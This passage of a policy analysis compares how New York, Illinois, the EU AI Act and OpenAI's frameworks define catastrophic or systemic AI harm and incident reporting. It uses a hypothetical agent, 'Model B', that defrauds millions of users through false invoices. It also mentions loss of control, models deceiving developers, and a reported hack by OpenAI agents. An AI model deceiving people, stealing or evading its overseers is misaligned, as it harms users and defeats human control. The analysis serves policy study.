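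Lawyers writing about the amendment gave the definition little attention. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the revenue test, the lower penalties and the later start date as changes, but not the definition of harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the move to harm "from a single incident" only as a revision of language. Cooley also says the amendment removed an annual audit and a whistleblower section, although the version of the bill that the amendment repealed contains neither.

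### Why New York switched

Hochul's public reason was consistency between states. She said the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine reprinted, she called the agreed changes "certain clarifications". The memo mentions published frameworks, 72-hour reports and a new state office, but not the casualty figure or the counting rule.

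City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with the exact wording of the weaker California law, and that legislators then negotiated some measures back in. Andrews, writing for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the alignment as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

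None of these statements includes an argument for the single-incident clause itself. The parties most likely adopted it as part of a block of text they had agreed to copy for other reasons. The final act goes further than California's by setting a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations, requiring ownership disclosures, and creating an office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. These additions support that explanation because they affect how the state learns of incidents or enforces the law but do not change which harms count. The negotiations were private, though, so someone may have argued over the clause there.

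New York thus copied a limit that California had tightened without explanation. The sponsors had described the original bill as protection against "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm and destruction". Widespread harm can come from several separate events, but under the amended text such harm often won't count.

### Illinois and the word "fraud"

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Capitol News Illinois described it as modeled on the California and New York laws and as part of a push by states to build a national framework. Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling. He warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people". The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in an Illinois Senate Democrats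 statement that safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Her phrase fits the act's definition better than Pritzker's does, because the single-incident clause excludes costs spread thinly over many people.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines catastrophic risk in the same words as New York's law, including its three exclusions, except that it writes "50" instead of "fifty" and gives the billion dollars in figures. Its list of crimes an unsupervised model might commit is "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense", the same wording as in the California and New York laws and in the earlier version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's client note on SB 315 gives the list as "murder, assault, fraud, extortion, or theft", but neither Illinois text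 lists fraud.

The firm may have been paraphrasing "theft by false pretense", which covers most of what people ordinarily call fraud, including Model B's invoices. The extra word would matter for deception that takes nobody's property. Suppose an unsupervised agent forges safety certificates for a bridge and 60 people die when it collapses. That could be fraud without being theft, and the enacted list would cover it only if the agent had also evaded control or if prosecutors could call the deaths murder or assault. Wiley Rein's summary of the New York law contains a different error. It adds the condition that loss of control must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". In the statute's list of reportable incidents, that condition applies only to deception of the developer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists Illinois's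 crimes correctly.

The same words can have different meanings in the two states because each has its own criminal code. In New York, assault generally means causing injury. In Illinois, it means making someone fear a blow, while the blow itself is battery, which is not on the list. A court would probably read "assault" broadly enough to cover a machine that injures 60 people, since a definition built around deaths and serious injuries makes little sense otherwise, but the identical wording was supposed to settle that question already.

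Illinois's main addition is a yearly outside audit, and its scope also depends on the definition. The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, so it could find Model B's developer compliant without looking at the thefts. Incident reporting, which goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, is limited in the same way. Illinois's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, like New York's, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

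### Other definitions on offer

SB 53's July 2025 text and three definitions that New York and Illinois lawmakers drafted in 2025 and 2026 all differed from the definition those two states adopted. The Illinois bills had different sponsors, and OpenAI supported SB 3444 while Anthropic supported SB 3261, according to Fortune (2026).

| Bill | Harm required | Counting rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|

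| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 text | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | None | Replaced in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage | None in PPC Land's summary | In a Senate committee, April 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3261 | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries; separately, harm to one child | "Incident", in Fortune's summary; none needed for a child | Proposed, April 2026 |

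Another Illinois bill, HB 4799, copied its title and structure from California. The House sent the bill to the Rules Committee in February (Illinois General Assembly, *AI Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

SB 3444 used a severity threshold to limit developers' liability, the opposite of the threshold's purpose in the enacted laws. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the developer would also have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model.

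Under a liability shield, counting separate incidents together helps the developer. If SB 3444 let all of Model B's thefts count together, they would add up to a critical harm, and a careful developer that had published its documents would owe the victims nothing. A person who lost $300 would lose the right to claim because millions of others had also lost $300. If the thefts had totaled only $900 million, the shield would not apply and every victim could sue. A single-incident clause would stop the thefts from being added together, so the clause that narrows a developer's duties in SB 315 would have narrowed its protection in SB 3444.

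Experts told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed it, also gave it a slim chance, in remarks reprinted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). He cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, the question left out the conditions attached to the exemption, so the result is weak evidence of opposition to the bill itself.

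SB 3261's incident-reporting rules used a figure of 50 people, but a developer would also be liable if its model caused a single child severe emotional distress, bodily injury or death, including by self-harm. Harm to one child after months of conversation could therefore qualify without any wider event.

### One definition in three states

The shared definition lets a developer run one set of catastrophic-risk assessments and use the results in all three states. Latham & Watkins expected existing compliance programs to need only "modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine called the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard" because the same companies offer the same models everywhere.

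Regulators also benefit. An event that counts as a critical safety incident in one state should count in the others, so three agencies can compare reports without translating between definitions. California's 15-day deadline also matters less once New York's and Illinois's deadlines take effect, because a company that must report to New York within 72 hours has little reason to delay its report to California.

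With a shared definition, all three states' laws now have the same gaps. If New York had kept its original definition, the developer of Model B would have had to plan for the thefts under at least one state's law, and to publish that plan where officials in California and Illinois could read it. Under the shared wording, no state will receive such a plan. Theft and consumer-protection laws still apply in all three, but mostly after people have lost money. Three different definitions would also have given lawmakers some evidence about which one worked, such as whether a law without a counting rule produced useful warnings or too many reports.

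Uniformity also makes a gap harder to close. A state that changed its counting rule would bring back the patchwork that Hochul and the industry praised the amendment for avoiding. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states might not be allowed to close the gap.

Unlike California, New York and Illinois at least have a routine occasion to look for one. From January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois, the agencies' yearly reports must include any recommended updates to the law, which could include changes to the definition of harm. New York's new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation if they serve the act's purpose, and it might use that power to ask developers for totals of small losses across many users. A developer could object that the legislature deliberately limited the act to single incidents. The office would have trouble showing otherwise, because the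 legislature removed a definition without that limit only months after enacting it.

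## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Unlike the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which cover the same kind of model, the Act defines this risk without a minimum number of deaths, a sum of money or a requirement that the harm come from a single incident. Deciding which risks are systemic takes judgment, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers guidance. The rules for reporting harm that has already happened are narrower and are based on individual incidents.

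### Article 3(65) part by part

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", has "a significant impact on the Union market", and can spread "at scale across the value chain".

High-impact capabilities are those that equal or surpass what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. The act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*). The Commission can also classify a model this way based on other criteria. The act defines systemic risk as risk specific to these capabilities. If a small, old chatbot gives the same bad dosing advice as the newest model, it is hard to call that risk specific to the newest model.

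A significant impact on the Union market, meaning the EU's single market, can result from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act does not quantify "significant". Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If the two are multiplied, a 1% chance of a €2 billion loss is about equal to a near-certain loss of €20 million. The definition does not distinguish between losing the €20 million in one night and losing it over a year.

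The value chain consists of the companies that build products on a model, and their customers. Harm that accumulates is easy to describe as spreading through this chain. For example, a flaw in a model that hundreds of firms use in their hiring software could do a little damage to each of several million applicants. A disaster at one site is harder to describe this way, because an explosion does not spread from one software company to the next. One could answer that the dangerous capability does spread, since every business that buys access to the model gets it.

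| Part of the definition | State laws | Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage | "Significant impact", with no number |
| Counting rule | A single incident | None |
| Conduct | Weapons help, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, evading control | None listed |
| Causal link | The developer's work materially contributes | The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities |

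Model B, the imaginary agent that steals $300 from each of 5 million people, would be treated differently in Europe, where no counting rule stops its developer from adding the thefts together. Thousands of users run the agent, so its reach is wide, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property. The developer's best argument would be that the risk is not "specific" to the newest models, because older ones write false invoices just as well. The dispute would therefore be about whether the model's abilities made a difference, not about the spread of the losses over many events.

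The drawback of a term like "significant impact" is uncertainty. A developer knows roughly what to look for when the threshold is "more than 50 people", but with "significant impact" it cannot easily tell when it has looked enough, and a regulator would have trouble proving that it stopped too early.

### Where the texts mention democracy

Several EU texts deal with harm to democracy or public debate, and it is easy to attribute the words of one to another.

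| Text | What it mentions | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Neither democratic processes nor public debate; the nearest phrase is "the society as a whole" | Developers of the most capable models |
| AI Act, Recital 110 | Harm to democratic processes, as an example of systemic risk | Nobody directly; recitals explain a law but do not create duties |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 1.1 | "democratic processes", in a list of examples | Companies that signed the Code |
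| Code of Practice, Appendix 1.4 | Manipulation that "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights" | Companies that signed the Code, in every assessment |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34(1)(c) | "civic discourse" and elections, in Hacker and colleagues' summary | Very large online platforms and search engines |

Only the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, refers to civic discourse. Its duties on systemic risk apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess four groups of systemic risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and the victims of gender-based violence. The law sets no threshold for the severity of the harm and does not require a triggering event. Hacker and colleagues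 note that it expressly recognizes behavioral addiction, which develops over many visits.

The passage on civic discourse is also the least developed. The law's recitals explain the other three groups in some detail but not this one. The same paper attributes this to lasting disagreement among member states about how responsible platforms should be for political speech.

Because of these differences, a social network must assess a slow decline in the quality of public debate on its platform. The developer of a chatbot that belongs to no large platform has to consider such a decline only as harm to society as a whole, or under the Code's entry on manipulation.

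The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a model runs inside a platform, as many now do. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a very large platform that has managed its risks under the Digital Services Act is presumed to have met the AI Act's matching duties for a model built into it, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if platforms examine the model and the recommendation system together. Their main example is the chatbot Grok, which produced sexualized images of real people that X then distributed.

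### Appendix 1 of the Code

Independent experts wrote the Code, which developers can choose to sign and follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way.

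The first appendix to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how to recognize a systemic risk. It lists five types, taken from Article 3(65) of the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its many examples of these include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, the environment, economic security and concentration of power. Many of these build up gradually. Public mental health, for instance, usually worsens person by person.

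The appendix then turns to what makes a risk systemic. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the three requirements of Article 3(65). Six others are "contributing", so a risk can be systemic without them:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialize fast, perhaps before anyone can respond;
- it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions;
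- it is hard or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause harm out of proportion to their number.

Speed and disproportionate impact describe a sudden catastrophe, such as a single attacker releasing a pathogen, while reach describes accumulating harm. Chain reactions and irreversibility can apply to both, since public trust in news sources may take as long to recover as a contaminated river. The Code does not rank the six characteristics.

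Two less visible provisions also favor counting small harms together. The glossary defines "model" to include all the versions that "in aggregate" make up a systemic risk, so a developer cannot divide the harm among ten releases of one model and find each part acceptable. Under the recitals, signatories should also extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. A mild effect on 2 million users calls for a different judgment if the company expects 200 million by next year.

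The appendix ends with four specified risks. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, stresses that providers must assess all four, whatever other risks they identify.

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes an attack or accident easier or worse.
2. Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
3. Cyber offence: the model enables "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure.
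4. Harmful manipulation: the model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs".

The first three closely match the kinds of conduct in the state laws. Where those laws list murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model, the Code lists manipulation, the only entry largely about accumulating influence. It covers persuasion, deception and personalized targeting of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", particularly in multi-turn conversations and where people can't detect it. Google has signed the Code, and Google DeepMind's safety framework also has a manipulation threshold.

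A single act of manipulation can fall under this entry, such as a model tricking one central banker in one phone call. The word "strategic" may also exclude some gradual harm. In Li and colleagues' example, an assistant's sympathetic replies slowly harden a user's distrust of other people, but nobody is pursuing a goal. A developer could argue that its model has no strategy and just tends to agree with users. Model B fits the entry better because it deceives 5 million people into paying money they don't owe, which distorts behavior on a large scale and for a purpose. Under the Code, its developer would have good reason to assess the thefts as one of the four compulsory risks.

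### How Measure 2.1 brings other risks back

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires every signatory to adopt the four specified risks and to search for others, so a signatory may also have to manage risks outside the four.

A company whose chatbot may make some users emotionally dependent on it would first use the five types to list risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. The list would include emotional dependence as a risk to public mental health. In compiling it, the company must consider what it knows from monitoring the model in use, from serious incidents and near misses, and from anything relevant that the EU's AI Office has sent it or published. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk. The chatbot's reach, its number of end users and its ability to persuade all count toward a finding that the risk is systemic, and the Code lists the last two as sources.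 Finally, the company decides which risks on the list are systemic.

If a company decides that dependence is a systemic risk, it must follow the same procedure as for any other systemic risk, including those the Code specifies. It must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and set criteria for what is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not release the model until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already in use.

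If a developer decides that emotional dependence is not a systemic risk, none of this applies. It must still describe its search for risks in the model report it sends to the AI Office, so officials can at least ask how it reached that conclusion. The result depends heavily on the developer's own judgment, and the developer has an interest in a short list of risks. The AI Office has some influence because signatories must consider the information it provides. If it circulated research on emotional dependence, a developer could hardly leave the subject off its list without explanation. The Office can do this without amending the Code or the Act.

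Data on real-world use matter most here, since laboratory tests before release won't show how people change over a year of conversations. The Code lists methods for collecting such data, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and privacy-preserving log analysis. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office and signatories discussed on July 17, 2026 how information on models' use and behavior could be used in assessments of systemic risk.

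### Objections to the definition

Hacker and colleagues compared Article 3(65) with how finance and other fields use the term "systemic risk" and concluded that the EU's definition is too narrow in three ways.

The paper's first objection concerns the Code. During the negotiations, participants disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers to society or to give equal attention to violations of rights that are already happening. The four specified risks mostly reflect the first view. They leave out large-scale discrimination and the mass production of false statements, which the paper argues could threaten democratic institutions just as seriously. It acknowledges that Measure 2.1 could bring in other risks but doubts that companies or the AI Office will use it much. The criticism of the list is fair, but the paper somewhat understates Measure 2.1, which requires signatories to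 look for other risks, although they may not identify any.

The second objection is to the link with the most advanced models. How much that link excludes depends on the meaning of "specific", for which Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings.

On the strictest reading of "specific", a whole category of risk must be unique to the newest models. That would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. On the loosest reading, the risk only has to come from an ability the newest models have, such as writing fluent text, even if older ones share it. That would include most harms from chatbots. The paper favors a more open definition but argues that an intermediate reading is legally correct, under which the newest models must make the risk significantly greater. If an older model raises a novice's chance of building a weapon from 1%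 to 2% and a new one raises it to 10%, the risk is specific to the new one. If old and new models both wrongly reject 3% of older job applicants, the risk isn't specific to the new one, however many people apply.

This reading excludes much accumulating harm even without a counting rule, because such harm often grows as more people use a product rather than as the product becomes more capable. The paper adds that a model can lose its classification when better ones appear, even if it has just as many users and harms them just as much. It also notes that image models well behind the frontier have produced sexualized pictures of real people on a large scale.

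One argument for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models is that if a risk is the same in old and new models, strict duties for the new ones may achieve little, because a criminal can use an older one. That argument works well for deliberate misuse but less well for a habit-forming assistant with 300 million users, most of whom will use whatever version the company gives them. Hacker and colleagues would still limit which companies have to comply, for clarity and to spare small firms, but would state that limit separately, so that the law no longer implies that only the most advanced models can cause systemic harm.

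The last objection is to the market test. A narrow reading would exclude discrimination, damage to democratic debate and heavy energy use, which may be serious without having much effect on trade. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading in which fundamental rights are part of how the EU has built its market, and they point out that Article 3(65) mentions effects on fundamental rights. They concede that the wording isn't conclusive, because it still seems to require a separate impact on the market. The Digital Services Act has the same legal basis in the EU treaties as the AI Act but no such test, so the treaties did not force the drafters to include one.

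The comparison with finance gives critics of event-based rules only limited support. One definition the paper quotes, from the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, describes cumulative losses that follow "an event that ignites a series of successive losses". The losses add up across many banks, but an event has to start them, so even the older, financial meaning of systemic risk would not obviously include a standing condition. The criteria that Hacker and colleagues propose for AI go further and include collective harm greater than the sum of individual harms.

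### Reasons for a short list

For each specified risk, the Code requires signatories to define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do, including at least one level it has not yet reached. Evaluators can measure whether a model finds software vulnerabilities, but they have no agreed way to measure how far it has worn down trust between neighbors. For risks that aren't specified, a company may use other criteria if capability levels are unsuitable.

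A short list also makes compliance costs easier for providers to predict. Hacker and colleagues, who wanted a longer list, accept that including rights would have made this harder. Other laws already cover some of what was left off. A company that rejects job applicants because of their age or religion breaks EU equality law whether or not a frontier model made the decision, and data protection law applies to misuse of personal information.

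Three of the four specified risks match the conduct in the state laws, so an international developer can use one set of tests on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control for the EU, California and New York. The fixed minimum also protects against evasion, because a developer that had to identify every risk itself could conclude that its model posed none.

The argument from measurement is the most persuasive of these, but it cannot explain why manipulation, which is hard to measure, is on the list. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, discussed at its third meeting how to identify manipulation scenarios, which companies had already committed to assessing. Since the drafters included manipulation before the methods for assessing it were ready, they could have done the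 same with another risk.

### Reporting serious incidents

For harm that has already happened, the act uses the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
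- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to meet the severity threshold, which is far lower than the threshold for a catastrophic risk in the state laws. The causal link is also looser, since an indirect contribution counts. But the definition is narrower than Article 3(65) in one respect, because each entry requires an incident or malfunction that leads to a result. Neither the act nor SB 53 defines "incident". Gomez and colleagues observe that Article 3(65) refers to harm that spreads at scale, but that the act gives companies no way to detect a pattern across separate cases.

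The Code turns the definition into deadlines. They run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

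The report must describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events, and give the incident's start and end dates. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Like California's form, the report suits a single event better than an ongoing condition, although the Code accepts approximate dates when the exact ones are unclear.

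The five-day entry covers the theft of weights without mentioning injury, which makes it broader than anything in California's list. It is less clear whether a theft that has hurt nobody must be reported. The Code's glossary gives precedence to the act's definitions, and Article 3(49) requires one of four listed results. A developer could argue that a theft alone produces none of them, though that would be a risky argument to make to the body that enforces the act.

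Because serious harm to one person is enough to require a report, these rules can cover the worst cases within an accumulating harm. If a chatbot encourages delusions in thousands of users over a year and one of them has a severe breakdown, that breakdown is reportable as serious harm to mental health, though no state law would require a report on it. The slight worsening in thousands of other users would still go unreported, as would the total harm.

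The entry on breaches of fundamental rights comes closest to covering small, repeated harms, because it has no severity threshold. For example, if a model that sorts job applications illegally marked down older people and 200,000 of them lost a chance of an interview, the breach of equality law could be reportable, even though each rejection may be a minor loss. Gomez and colleagues doubt that this entry works in practice. Before a developer can use it, someone has to list every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one, and work out how each breach would show up in the developer's data.

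Two provisions of the Code cover groups of incidents, but neither makes incidents reportable that are not serious individually. A developer may combine several similar serious incidents into one report if they occur close together, which saves paperwork, but each must already be serious by itself. A report must also include patterns from the developer's monitoring that may be connected with the incident, including totals of near misses. Officials could learn a great deal from those totals, but they receive them only after a serious incident.

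Article 3(61) of the act does combine harm across borders, by defining a "widespread infringement" as an unlawful act that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. One version covers breaches with common features that the same operator commits at the same time in at least three countries. Model B's thefts might qualify if a court treated its developer as the operator, since the same practice would be hurting people in France, Spain and Poland at once. Article 73 sets a two-day deadline for reporting such infringements, but it concerns high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, and the Code's deadlines for general-purpose models don't use the term. The developer could therefore treat the thefts as 5 million separate losses of $300, none of them serious harm to property.

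### The AI Office since August 2026

Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists four main powers that the Commission's AI Office now has. The office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models and obtain access to them (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million, compared with SB 53's $1 million per violation.

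The Commission also opened complaint channels for the public, for companies that build on general-purpose models and for whistleblowers. Anyone can use the public channel to report a suspected breach within the AI Office's remit. California's form is for critical safety incidents, but this channel is for breaches of the act, so a complainant doesn't have to show that a particular event caused a death or injury. If thousands of people complained about the same behavior in the same chatbot, the Office would have evidence of a pattern that no single incident report contains. The Office can decide whether to look for such patterns.

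The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, within weeks of gaining its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Some of the pressure came from the hack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI may still have met its reporting duty, because the Office keeps incident reports confidential and the five-day deadline might not yet have expired when the post appeared. If OpenAI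 did file a report, it apparently had not reached the legislators who wrote the rule.

The requests and questions gather information but do not settle what a "significant impact" is or how much accumulating harm amounts to a systemic risk. The Commission has asked about gradual harm more directly under the Digital Services Act. On December 2, the day the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery began to apply, it sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that make such images. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), it asked whether the companies had assessed the risk that their services might fuel gender-based violence, which they must answer even if no one has identified an incident.

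## How developers define severe harm

Some developers had their own severity thresholds before any legislature enacted one. OpenAI, for example, published figures in 2023. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that all the frontier companies have since signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which call on them to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless mitigated.

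Most of the resulting documents describe what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. These capability thresholds depend on a judgment about how much harm would be intolerable, and some companies state that judgment much more precisely than others. Since SB 53 took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic have each kept two documents, a voluntary one with the company's own thresholds and one written to satisfy regulators.

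### OpenAI's figures and its five criteria

A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even on the lowest reading, 2,000 people and $200 billion, these thresholds are about 40 and 200 times California's. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same sum of money but referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals" instead of thousands.

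The footnote is broader than the state laws in two ways. It covers economic damage of any kind, including the lost sales that SB 53 may leave out. It also doesn't prevent OpenAI from adding up losses from separate thefts, so Model B, the imaginary agent that steals $300 at a time, could reach $200 billion after about 667 million thefts.

The missing rule matters for cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues use an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Added up over a year, ordinary cybercrime may already cause severe harm by OpenAI's figure, though few if any single attacks come close. A model that increased the annual total by 40% would add $200 billion. The footnote leaves open whether a year's attacks count together, so it is unclear whether that increase would be a severe harm.

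OpenAI applies a second test when it chooses which capabilities to track. Tracking a capability means testing for it in every major release and preparing safeguards before a model reaches a set level. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. there is a plausible causal route to severe harm;
2. evaluations can measure the capability;
3. a realistic scenario leads to harm of the required severity;
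4. the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
5. the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable".

Under the fifth criterion, people must feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm must be inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. Slow harm can therefore qualify, such as an engineered virus that kills people over two years and that no vaccine or treatment could stop. A chatbot that leaves millions of people more isolated over several years would probably not qualify, because the harm is not immediate and the company could change the chatbot, although its users might not get their old friendships back.

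In April 2025, three areas met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" level, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which also requires them during development.

Two of OpenAI's High levels are partly about the number of attacks. The cybersecurity level exists because a model could increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks", and the biological one because terror attacks with known agents could become more frequent. Ten thousand extra ransomware attacks on small firms would fall within the danger OpenAI describes, even if the largest cost only $2 million. Under the state laws, each attack would be a separate incident, and none would come near the $1 billion threshold. So although the fifth criterion favors sudden disasters, OpenAI's framework takes some account of harm that accumulates, but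 only through weapons or hacking.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The 2023 version also tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the top level if it could write something persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described this as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

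OpenAI's April 2025 framework leaves out persuasion risks because they do not fit its definition of severe harm and because many of them require "solutions at a systemic or societal level". Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, with the headline claim that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". The headline slightly overstates the change, since OpenAI said that it would deal with these risks elsewhere.

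The first reason depends on the units of measurement as well as the amounts. If a model's messages swung a national election, many people would consider the harm enormous, but nobody could say how many deaths it caused or what it cost. A definition based on deaths and dollars excludes such a harm, however large. The state laws use the same units, so they would not cover it even without their single-incident clause.

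OpenAI did not apply this reasoning to AI self-improvement, which it tracks because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in capabilities might have severe and perhaps irremediable consequences. The acceleration wouldn't injure anyone by itself, but it might lead to harm, and a critic could make the same argument about a model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything.

The framework also created "research categories" for capabilities that do not meet all five criteria but could cause or contribute to severe harm and need more study. OpenAI promises to keep developing ways to measure them. In the same revision, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons into these categories but not persuasion, and neither of its two reasons explains why. Needing society's help is a poor reason to stop studying a risk, and the research categories were designed for capabilities that fail the criteria.

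The blogger thezvi made a similar objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denied that this "gets OpenAI off the hook". He also reported that OpenAI's model o3, when prompted to evaluate the argument, described it as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's output isn't much evidence, but the recommendation is reasonable.

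### Manipulation in OpenAI's legal document

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, which covers its duties under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. It defines this as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" of property losses "arising from a single incident". OpenAI's other definition has much higher thresholds, in the thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, and no rule for counting harm across incidents.

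The second definition does not quite match the California statute, which counts serious injuries together with deaths, because OpenAI mentions only fatalities. If an unsupervised model attacked a chemical plant, killed 10 people and seriously injured 60, all 70 casualties would count under the statute, but only the 10 deaths would count toward OpenAI's figure. The word "including" probably resolves this mismatch, since the general phrase "severe harm" could cover the injuries. It also makes the single-incident clause only an example of a systemic risk, so OpenAI could add accumulating harms without rewriting the definition.

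The document covers the Code's four specified risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In cybersecurity, for instance, Tier 1 is roughly what an attacker could get from public sources, while a Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Loss of control includes conduct that would be theft if a human did it, so Model B's thefts would fall under this heading. Its tiers are based on a model's autonomy and skill at deception, not on how much it might steal.

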